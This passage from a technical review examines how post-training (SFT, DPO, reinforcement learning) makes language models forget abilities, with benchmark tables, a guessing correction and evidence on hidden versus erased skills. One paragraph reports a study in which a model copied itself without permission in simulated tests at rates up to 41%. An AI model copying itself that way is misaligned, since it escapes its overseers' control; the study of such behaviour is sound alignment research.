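| Method | MMLU, 3:1 | MMLU, 2:2 | MMLU, 1:3 | Win rate, 3:1 | Win rate, 2:2 | Win rate, 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
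| Sequential | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Mix | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, ALRIGHT beat sequential training by at most 2.8 points and did very slightly worse at the equal split. MAXRIGHT won two of its three comparisons. Harmon and colleagues summarise the effect as about 2% on MMLU and class it as low forgetting. The 2% figure is a fair rough estimate of joint training's advantage, but the table doesn't measure forgetting, because it compares only finished models. Scores for the base model and for the model after SFT alone would show how much DPO had lowered performance.

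The win rates differ far more, by 20 to 31 points between sequential training and either of the two new methods. This seems odd, because DPO came last and its objective should have benefited most. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 wrote the SFT examples. A judge from the same family may rate that style of answer higher, and a long DPO phase may have trained that style out of the model.

Other researchers have since proposed other ways to combine the two kinds of training, including *UFT* and *SRFT*, a single-stage method from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026). Combining them does not always work. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* studied models that read images as well as text. SFT on long worked solutions helped these models with difficult questions but made them wordy and worse at easy ones, while reinforcement learning encouraged short answers. According to Niu and colleagues,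 the study found no synergy even when training interleaved the two.

### When the second stage does no harm

In some models, the second stage largely preserves the effects of the first. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and then went through reinforcement learning. Their scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, hardly fell. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point because it trains on the model's own answers.

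The second stage may even repair damage from the first. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which SFT partly broke up the network of concepts that a model uses in reasoning, and reinforcement learning then reconnected it. Whether a round ends with a net loss depends on both stages, so testing only the second could overstate or understate the loss.

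SFT can also make the later stage less effective, so more SFT is not always better preparation. *GIFT* (2026) points out that if SFT has narrowed a model to a few answers, a KL penalty tied to that model will make it harder for reinforcement learning to explore others. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which checkpoints with higher SFT scores produced weaker models after identical reinforcement learning. Niu and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which a stronger SFT model consistently led to a better final one.

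### Splitting a data budget between the stages

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied how to divide training data between SFT and preference tuning. They fixed the total number of examples, at sizes from 100 to 20,000, and varied the share used for SFT from all to none, with preference pairs making up the rest. They did more than 1,000 training runs on Llama and Qwen base models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly using DPO for preference tuning. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

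With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. As the number of examples grew beyond that, the best results came from making a larger share of them preference data. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

DPO worked poorly without SFT first, especially in mathematics. Even with 10,000 preference pairs, it barely improved the base model. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO raised performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%.

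To find the cause, they read 50 answers from each of several models. The base model often replied with a bare word or phrase, even when told to use numbered steps. DPO alone produced more step-by-step answers, but not in the required format. Step-by-step solutions are so unlike the base model's usual answers that the DPO objective penalises moving towards them. Lowering β, which weakens that penalty, helped slightly. Doing a little SFT first worked much better, because DPO then started from a reference model that already wrote in steps. *ACLArena* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that use search tools, where reinforcement learning without prior SFT reduced the share of answers in a valid format.

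Annotation costs made little difference to the advice. With GPT-4o as the annotator, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference judgment $0.0011. Extra SFT data was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than judgments.

The study shows that SFT and preference tuning can help each other on a task that both of them train. Raghavendra and colleagues trained and tested each skill separately, so that training on several tasks at once would not blur the results. A model trained on school mathematics was tested only on mathematics, so the study would have missed any decline in its summaries, its French or its knowledge of history. Every run was also a single round from a base model. The experiments therefore don't test Raghavendra's assumption about a single round, whether it means that findings from one round hold for many or that the model keeps its general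 capability.

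## Thirty public models compared question by question

Harmon and colleagues tested the assumption on models that developers had already released. They assembled almost 30 pairs, each with a post-trained model and the checkpoint its developers started from. Both models in a pair answered the same questions from 12 public benchmarks, which cover close to 100 subjects and skills, from abstract algebra to movie recommendations. The 2026 version of their paper adds six mathematics tests with written answers. Because they kept the result for every question, they could count how many answers each kind of training changed from right to wrong and how many it changed from wrong to right.

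### Correcting for lucky guesses

Suppose a benchmark has N questions, and a_i is 1 if the model gets question i right and 0 if it doesn't. Forgetting (F) and backward transfer (BT) are the shares of all questions that change in each direction:

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}\qquad BT=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

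Guessing inflates both numbers on multiple-choice tests, since a model can guess right before training and wrong afterwards without losing any knowledge. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. There is then one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers, so a model with average accuracy ā owes a share (1 − ā)/(k − 1) of its score to luck. They multiply that share by the error rate after training and subtract the result:

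$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}})\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

The chance share of backward transfer works out to the same product.

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answers become right, raw forgetting is 10%. The share due to chance is (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 8%. Harmon and colleagues use the same accuracies in their example but give an adjusted figure of "about 6%", which doesn't follow from their printed formula. The formula does give the right answer in a simple case. If both sets of answers to yes-or-no questions are coin flips, raw forgetting is 25%, and the correction removes all of it.

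In the earlier example, a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right both before and after training, but 150 change each way. If each question has four options, raw forgetting and raw backward transfer are both 15%, the chance share is (0.3/3) × 0.3 = 3%, and the adjusted figures are both 12%. The result was similar when Alibaba turned its 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model into an assistant. The model's accuracy, corrected for guessing, rose from 69.7% to 71.3%, while it lost 8.0% of the questions and gained 8.9%.

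The correction probably removes too little. It treats a lucky guess before training and an error after it as independent, but a model is likely to still be guessing on the questions it guessed on before. Suppose a model reliably answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on the rest, getting 100 of them right. If it is retested without further training, about 75 of those 100 answers will now be wrong, and about 75 of the 300 wrong guesses will now be right. The formula subtracts 3 percentage points from the raw 7.5%, so the unchanged model appears to have forgotten 4.5% of the questions.

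Two results suggest that the error is smaller in practice. Harmon and colleagues ran each test at least three times, and the overall trends stayed the same when they recounted forgetting using only questions on which two runs of the same model agreed. They also tested Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that went through further reinforcement learning on scattered computers. It hardly improved even on the mathematics it was trained for, and they conjecture that it had barely changed, which makes it close to an untrained control. It showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Weaker models guess more often, so their background noise is probably higher.

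### Results at each stage

The table gives adjusted figures as percentages of all questions, not of those a model originally answered correctly. The overall columns exclude the written-answer mathematics tests. Harmon and colleagues sort the questions into groups, including "culture" and "knowledge".

| Stage | Model after training | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Forgetting: culture | Forgetting: knowledge |
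|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5 Instruct 3B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 6.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 8.0 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 23.4 |
| | Qwen2.5 Instruct 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 13.2 |
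| | R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 6.0 | 10.0 | 18.8 | 15.3 |
| | R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 20.1 |
| | R1-Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 11.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 | 27.0 | 25.4 |
| | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | 49.9 | 33.8 |
| Further reasoning training, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 | 12.1 | 5.7 |
| | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| | LIMO 32B | 2.6 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
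| Further reasoning training, much data | OpenThinker 7B | 12.6 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 | 16.4 | 5.6 |
| | OpenCodeReasoner 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| | OpenCodeReasoner 14B | 14.9 | 5.8 | 20.9 | 11.5 |

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a general assistant, changed 7% to 11% of answers from right to wrong (forgetting) in the models shown, and slightly more from wrong to right. The largest gains were in multiple-choice mathematics, where 16% to 19% of answers went from wrong to right. Larger Qwen2.5 models showed less forgetting. This effect was stronger in the versions specialised for code, where forgetting fell from 13.0% at 3 billion parameters to 8.4% at 32 billion.

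These comparisons cover a developer's whole recipe. Llama 3's had six rounds, so the Llama row can't show what the first of them did.

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long solutions before answering, caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning and brought larger gains. QwQ and Qwen2.5 Instruct 32B started from the same base model, but QwQ forgot slightly less and gained slightly more overall. On the written mathematics tests, QwQ newly solved 54.8% of the problems, compared with 18.6% for Qwen2.5 Instruct.

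The effect of further training on a finished assistant depended on the amount and content of the data. After training on small sets of worked solutions (s1.1 and LIMO), models got 3% to 8% of the questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly, and they improved mainly at written mathematics. With large sets, this share ranged from 3% to 18%, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the variation.

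Forgetting differed between training recipes even when models shared a starting point. Four models with 7 billion parameters all began as Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B, but s1.1 forgot 7.7% of the questions, OpenThinker3 8.4%, OpenThinker 12.6% and OpenCodeReasoner 17.7%.

Llama 3.1 8B offers a similar comparison for base models. Harmon and colleagues list OpenMath2, a mathematics model, among those that started as assistants, but the starting scores they report for it are the Llama base model's, so the table above groups it with the base models. Starting from that same base model, forgetting was 10.8% with Meta's assistant recipe, 9.3% with training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and 28.8% with OpenMath2's mathematics data. Measuring only one of these effects would give a poor idea of the others, which is a problem for the methodological reading of Raghavendra's phrase even for a single round.

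### Right answers in the wrong form

Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct forgot 21.4% of the questions, while R1-Distill Qwen 7B, which started from the same mathematics base model, forgot 8.7%. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct often failed to follow the prompt's instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

The OpenCodeReasoner models were trained narrowly, on programming problems. When a question's options were numbers, the models would answer with the number instead of the letter the prompt required. They also put some answers inside Python code, for example as a variable that the program then printed.

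The scoring software looked for a final line such as "Answer: B", so it could mark a correct answer in another format as wrong. Harmon and colleagues therefore had another language model extract the answers. This reduced the losses of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, but the model was still an outlier and the general pattern did not change. Strange formatting thus accounts for some of the measured forgetting, but apparently not most of it.

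The prompt can affect the results as much as the extraction does. Harmon and colleagues also examined models whose developers had continued pretraining on large amounts of code. When given only an instruction, these models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. For example, a model might answer a question about an American president and then start writing code. With a few worked examples in the prompt, forgetting was only 6.4% to 8.0%, so in the main comparison they gave base models worked examples and assistants only instructions.

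That choice is fair to each model, but base models and assistants then differ in their prompts as well as their training. An assistant may do worse partly because its prompt has no examples to copy.

### What the losses in culture and knowledge consist of

Nearly every model that started from a base model lost the most in the culture and knowledge groups. These groups are narrower than their names, so the losses don't necessarily mean that post-training erases facts about the world. The culture group consists of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. One is to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and the other is to recommend a film similar to several others. The knowledge group consists of two sets of general questions, an object-counting task, and questions about short stories.

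Most of the academic facts are in other question groups. In liberal arts, which includes history, geography, law and world religions, forgetting was between 5% and 9% for the Qwen2.5 and Llama assistants. In science and technology it was between 4% and 7%. If post-training were wiping out factual knowledge in general, forgetting should have been high in these groups too.

The change of prompt may explain part of the concentration. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, those that started from a base model lost 15% to 19% of the culture questions, while LIMO, s1.1 and OpenThinker2 lost 4% to 8%. These three started from an assistant, so the comparison used the same kind of prompt before and after training. The two groups were also trained differently, so this evidence is only suggestive.

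The hint is stronger in the knowledge group. There, the share of answers that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model truly knew fell from 69.4% to 61.3% with instruction tuning, then rose to 71.2% after training on the small amount of reasoning data used for s1.1. A few worked solutions are unlikely to have retaught the model the missing facts, so at least some of the lost answers were probably still recoverable.

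### Why this is less forgetting than earlier research found

Harmon and colleagues contrast their results with research on continual learning, most of which reports severe forgetting. For instance, they cite Luo and colleagues, who found that models with 1 to 7 billion parameters lost about 10% on MMLU during continual fine-tuning, and that larger models lost more. They attribute the contrast to differences between how researchers set up such experiments and how developers post-train models.

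The main difference seems to be the breadth of the data. A typical continual-learning experiment trains a model on one narrow task and then another, with no data to maintain its other abilities, whereas developers of general assistants mix many kinds of task. Harmon and colleagues also found more forgetting in released models when the training data covered only mathematics or code, and OpenMath2 did at least as badly as the models in the older literature.

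Selection probably contributes too. Developers test their models and tend not to release the ones that training has ruined, so a survey of public models will miss the worst runs.

Part of the contrast comes from labelling. Harmon and colleagues class a 10% drop on MMLU as high forgetting when they summarise the literature, but on their own scale anything under 10% is low and 10% to 20% is moderate. By raw count, the Llama assistant's 10.8% loss is no better than the one Luo and colleagues measured, but the assistant also gained 11.4% on other questions, so its average held steady. Good post-training recipes therefore still break a substantial number of previously correct answers, while fixing about as many wrong ones.

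The survey can't establish what makes a recipe good, because the models differ in several ways at once. Harmon and colleagues regrouped the models to try to separate these influences, and concluded that broad data reduces forgetting, that small amounts of data do little harm, and that SFT and reinforcement learning hardly differ. But a reinforcement learning model in their sample may also differ from the SFT model it is compared with in size, starting checkpoint and dataset. They describe a steady relationship between forgetting and data volume, although their results show no clear trend once the amount of data is large. Mixing the weights of a few trained models with those of their starting checkpoints did not reliably reduce forgetting.

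### CapTrack: controlled training and a wider set of abilities

In *CapTrack*, Thede and colleagues dealt with some of these problems by training the models themselves. They took seven finished assistants from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them further on legal or medical material. The SFT sets had 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field, and the DPO sets had 126,000 preference pairs, 40% of them from that field. They made one pass through each dataset, using SFT alone, DPO alone, or SFT followed by DPO.

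The tests draw on 28 benchmarks and include behaviour that multiple-choice questions can't measure, such as keeping track of a conversation, citing sources and choosing the right software tool. Thede and colleagues report each change relative to the starting model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, scored 14 of the 52 measures. Repeating the comparisons with other judges changed the results by about one percentage point.

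SFT did far more damage than DPO. When Thede and colleagues gave both methods the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size, the average change was −12.7% with SFT and about −2.5% with DPO. Learning less does not explain DPO's smaller drop, because in the main legal runs it improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, by 15.4%, compared with 9.6% for SFT. The larger Llama model gained 4.9% with DPO and nothing with SFT, although SFT did slightly better on some of the other models.

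The damage also varied greatly between model families. These are the changes after SFT on the legal data, averaged over the sizes in each family:

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the points an answer should include | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullet points, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

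Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly in mathematics and programming. The largest loss of ability was in languages other than English, where Llama's score dropped by 29.4%. Even DPO lowered multilingual scores by about 9% in the affected families. Llama became 16.6% worse at following earlier instructions over several turns of conversation, and Gemma became 10.2% worse.

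Some of what Thede and colleagues count as forgetting is only a change in default behaviour, such as giving shorter answers without emojis, which a lawyer may prefer. In another test, they cut off the end of a long prompt so that the question was missing, and after SFT Gemma's rate of attempting a reply fell by 54.9%. That could be an improvement, since there was no question to answer. They acknowledge this ambiguity and note that many models with large changes in default behaviour kept their underlying abilities. The average of −12.7% therefore overstates the loss of general capability in the narrower sense of what a model can still do when prompted properly.

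DPO after SFT undid much of the harm. Llama's loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of the expected points went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it.

Thede and colleagues agree with Harmon and colleagues that the largest losses are often not in factual knowledge, and that trained models can get worse at answering in the form the user asked for. But Harmon and colleagues generally found less forgetting in larger models, whereas Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting except in citing sources, where small models did worse. Neither result is conclusive, because the first comes mostly from one family of models and the second from only two or three sizes per family.

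They also differ on the value of broad data. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with Tülu 3's general data and found that the model retained some abilities better and others worse. This only partly tests the value of broad data, because half of the legal SFT mixture was already general. A model trained only on code or mathematics, like the worst cases in the survey of public models, has much more to gain from a broader mix.

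*CapTrack* provides stronger evidence about the training method. Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, but they compared models that others had built in different ways. Thede and colleagues also trained three mid-sized models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and measured an average change of about −4%, much closer to the result for DPO than for SFT. The GRPO runs used a different legal dataset of about 41,000 examples, so only the comparison between SFT and DPO was fully matched.

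## Whether a lost ability is erased or only harder to reach

When a model gets a question wrong that it got right before a round of post-training, the training may have overwritten whatever produced the right answer. Alternatively, the weights may still contain it but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. Most benchmarks score the two cases the same. The difference matters for repeated rounds because a later round could restore a hidden ability with little training, whereas developers would have to teach an erased one again.

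### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

An early public argument about this concerned GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the versions OpenAI released in March and June 2023 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and told them to reason step by step. Accuracy was 97.6% for the March version and 2.4% for the June version. The March version worked through four steps before correctly calling 17077 prime, while the June version just answered "No". Zou told Fortune (2023) that the model had stopped showing its reasoning "for reasons that are not clear".

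But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, none of which had a factor below 30. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Even when the March version wrote out its steps, it usually listed the possible divisors without dividing by any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the results did not show a loss of capability. In slides from that October, they added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring the capability out.

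Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include both primes and composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on an even mix. Guessing alone is unlikely to explain the March version's 84%, so that version probably had some relevant ability that the June version didn't show. Answers to one prompt are not enough to tell whether the June version had lost that ability, and outsiders could not retrain the model or examine its weights to find out.

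### Recovering facts by retraining

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that a fine-tuned model may infer the wrong task from a prompt. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, credit them with showing that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. If a new prompt restores an ability without giving away the answer, that is good evidence that the ability survived, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights. A failed prompt is much weaker evidence of erasure, since another prompt might have worked.

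Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used retraining instead. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

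To check whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at different points in training, retrained each one briefly on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training scored 96%. The questions were about fictional people and the retraining did not include the tested questions, so the model could only have known the answers from its earlier training. The researchers call this kind of loss spurious forgetting.

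Their test works well for arbitrary facts, because learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's. It is less conclusive for skills, because a model that improves at algebra after seeing some algebra problems may have either recovered an old skill or learned a new one.

### One student, two modes

In May 2026 a group of AI safety researchers looked for hidden abilities in full-sized assistants. They fine-tuned "student" models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on a different "teacher" model's answers to Alpaca, a set of general chat requests. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

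The group tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and Olympiads, two sets of mathematics problems that usually need long solutions. Scores fell more on harder problems. Some Alpaca requests involve simple mathematics, but removing them from the training data made no difference.

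The group considered four explanations:

- **The student imitates a weaker teacher.** Weaker teachers did tend to cause more harm, but Qwen models also got worse when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are. Across all the pairs of models, the fitted trend predicted substantial harm even from a teacher no better than its student.
- **The teacher's text is too surprising.** The less probable the student finds a text, the more training on it might disturb the weights. But this measure only weakly predicted the harm, and training on lists of three-digit numbers, which the students found even less probable, did much less damage.
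- **Training adds noise to the weights.** In that case, the student should do worse in every context.
- **The student adopts an unfamiliar way of reasoning.** Its mathematical ability would then survive, but it would be working in a style it had never learned to use well.

The two-mode experiment tested the noise explanation. The researchers trained one student on examples labeled "Mode A" or "Mode B" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Half the examples had the Mode A label and used the student's own original answers, and the other half had the Mode B label and used the teacher's answers. When the researchers gave the trained student the test problems under each label, its performance dropped only in Mode B.

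This is strong evidence against general noise, because the same weights produced both results. It also shows that a model can do badly in one context while keeping the ability in another. But it doesn't prove that an ordinary student, trained only on the teacher's answers, keeps its ability. The Mode A examples may have protected an ability that would otherwise have disappeared.

### Evidence that reasoning style is the cause

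The experiments on ordinary students help fill this gap. The researchers took students that had learned from Llama 8B and trained them a little more on their own original answers to general chat requests, which usually restored their mathematics scores quickly. A small set of chat answers could hardly have taught them competition mathematics, so most of the ability must still have been there.

They also started the Qwen student's reply with the opening of a solution by the original Qwen model. An opening can contain part of the solution, which would help any model, so they gave the same openings to Llama models for comparison. The Qwen student improved much faster than the Llama models, which is consistent with the opening mainly restoring its original way of solving problems.

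Two other Qwen models can reason at length before they answer. These models kept more of their ability when the researchers trained them only on the teacher's answers, with reasoning turned off, and then turned reasoning back on for the test.

The aspect of style that seems to matter here is the sequence of steps and checks a model uses to reach an answer, rather than its tone of voice. Training models on their own answers written in pirate speech did little harm, except on IFEval, which penalises some effects of that speech.

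Some evidence for recovery is weaker. A Qwen student that had learned from Llama 8B came closer to the original model when given up to 64 attempts at each Olympiads problem, but it did not catch up. This suggests that many correct solutions had become rarer but had not disappeared, though extra attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. Reinforcement learning on the same problems did not reliably restore performance either.

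LoRA leaves the original weights in place, which could also make the damage look shallower, so the researchers repeated the main tests with training that changed all the weights. Two Qwen students again did worse only in Mode B, and Qwen recovered fully after training on its own answers. Llama 70B, however, did worse in both modes and recovered only partly. The loss may be more lasting, or the model may have had trouble telling its own answers from those of the closely related 8B model.

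### What a larger test added

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found a similar loss when they trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers by Claude Opus. The answers were meant to teach a philosophy of impermanence that would make the model less likely to act in its own interest. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 70% to about 48%. Later training on Qwen's own answers to general requests raised the score to 71%.

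That recovery also reversed the intended effect of the training. The training had cut the rate of serious misconduct in simulated tests, such as the model copying itself without permission, from over 40% to about 2%, but the rate returned to 41% after the recovery training. Recovery can therefore show that an ability survived without showing that the model can use it alongside what it has since learned.

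Part of the loss came from answers that the model never finished. In a version of the experiment that changed all the weights, the trained model scored 50.5% and gave a usable final answer to only about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original. It still did worse than the original on the questions it finished. Its accuracy on those was 71%, about the same as the original's score on all the questions, but the questions it left unfinished were harder than average. A longer limit on answers would not have helped much, because the model's accuracy levelled off well before the existing limit.

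The results also give new support to the idea that surprising text causes the damage. In smaller experiments with Qwen3.5-4B, de la Fuente and Conmy found that teachers did more harm when the student assigned their text a lower probability. In the 32-billion-parameter LoRA runs, ignoring the 5% of Claude's tokens that Qwen rated least probable raised the GPQA score from 48% to 63%. This is compatible with the explanation based on reasoning style if a few surprising tokens are enough to shift the student into the teacher's style. A text's average improbability could then be a poor guide to the harm.

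### Bringing back the original model

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* takes a different approach, which doesn't require the tuned model to have kept its old abilities. It compares 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Eight specialised in mathematics, eight in programming, and three in estimating the nutritional content of meals. The fine-tuned models scored an average of 33.2 percentage points lower across 11 measures of general capability, or about 24 points lower without two measures from the nutrition models.

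One of those measures was whether a model recognized that a message had nothing to do with food. A nutrition model that failed to do so might reply to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. For a model based on Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 99.6% to 10.7%.

The method needs no further training. The fine-tuned model answers the question. The original model then writes the final reply, using the question, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The table gives average results in percent.

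| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned model | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Recognising messages that aren't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

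The method closed an average of 94.2% of the gap in general capability and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. It can also combine abilities in one reply. For example, if a user describes a meal in another language, it could use the specialist's estimate and answer in that language.

A control experiment shows that the method needs the original model. When the researchers gave the nutrition models their own first answers and the same instructions, the models recognised only 17.9% of the messages that weren't about food, even fewer than before. The method's success therefore doesn't show whether the fine-tuned weights still contain the lost ability, because the original model supplies it. The control doesn't prove that the ability was erased either, because seeing its own wrong answer may encourage a model to repeat it. Whether the ability is erased or only harder to reach may not matter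 much to a developer who keeps the original model and can afford to run both.

### Hidden and overwritten facts in the same model

Palit and colleagues found both kinds of loss in a single training run. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people. Each group's details, such as hometowns, came from a separate list. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details came only from the second group's list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those people, and then slowly declined.

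To explain this, they used a simplified memory in which the question about each fact i has a representation

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is the part common to all questions, e_i is the part specific to that fact, and α sets how much they share. Early in fine-tuning, the model's internal state h_a for an old fact changes at a rate of approximately

$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

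where δ̄ is the average error gradient from the new facts. This doesn't depend on the individual old fact, so all the old states move together towards the new answers. The old answers lose out, but the differences that distinguish one old fact from another remain. Once the model learns the new facts individually, the common shift starts to get in the way, and further training partly reverses it.

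Each update also changes the old facts in slightly different ways, and these changes build up. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the outputs of their small model, the sudden collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained. They consider only the slow decline catastrophic, because it erodes the facts themselves.

They then tested the explanation on OLMo 2 1B, a public language model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on documents containing new facts and tracked facts it already knew. Removing the single strongest direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of equal size did nothing. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones, so the edit did more than return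 the model to an earlier point in training.

OLMo recovered the old facts without any edit when the new documents described invented people with random details, but not when they described real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer. With the products, the common shift kept helping the model with the new facts, so training did not reverse it. Hidden abilities will therefore not always return on their own in a later round.

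This result comes from a small model learning facts from documents, and post-training may behave differently. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also found two kinds of change, with SFT suppressing some of the base model's internal features and repurposing others. A suppressed feature might be easy to reactivate, but a repurposed one may no longer serve its original function.

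### Lost in practice, and how to tell

Most users in effect lose an ability when their usual prompts no longer reach it, because they can't retrain a commercial model and may not know that a different prompt would work. In the GPT-4 comparison, the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. The code may have been just as good, but software that ran the answers automatically would have failed. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described the result in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*: "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can affect users much as a loss of capability would.

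Comparing a model's scores with ordinary prompts before and after post-training is therefore the right way to measure what users lose, but measuring what a developer could restore requires a separate test.

For facts, the split used by Zheng and colleagues provides most of that test. A developer would select facts that the base model knew, retrain the post-trained model on some of them, and test it on the rest. The developer would also give the same retraining to a comparison model that never learned the facts. If only the post-trained model can answer questions about the held-out facts, it must have kept the knowledge.

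Retraining on a skill may improve both the post-trained model and the comparison model, so the useful measure is how many examples each needs. If the skill survives, the post-trained model should need far fewer examples to recover it than the comparison model needs to learn it. If the post-trained model has no such advantage across several kinds of prompt and retraining, the skill is probably gone.

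## Anthropic, Llama 2 and Llama 3: rounds that restart from the base model

A developer who has kept the base model can start the next round of post-training from it, which discards whatever the last round did to the weights. The developer then doesn't have to find out whether a lost ability survives in the post-trained weights. Anthropic did something close to this in 2022, and Meta's developers describe doing so for Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). Data still carries over between rounds, though, and in Llama 2's case that seems to have been enough to make the model lose a skill.

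### Anthropic's weekly rounds

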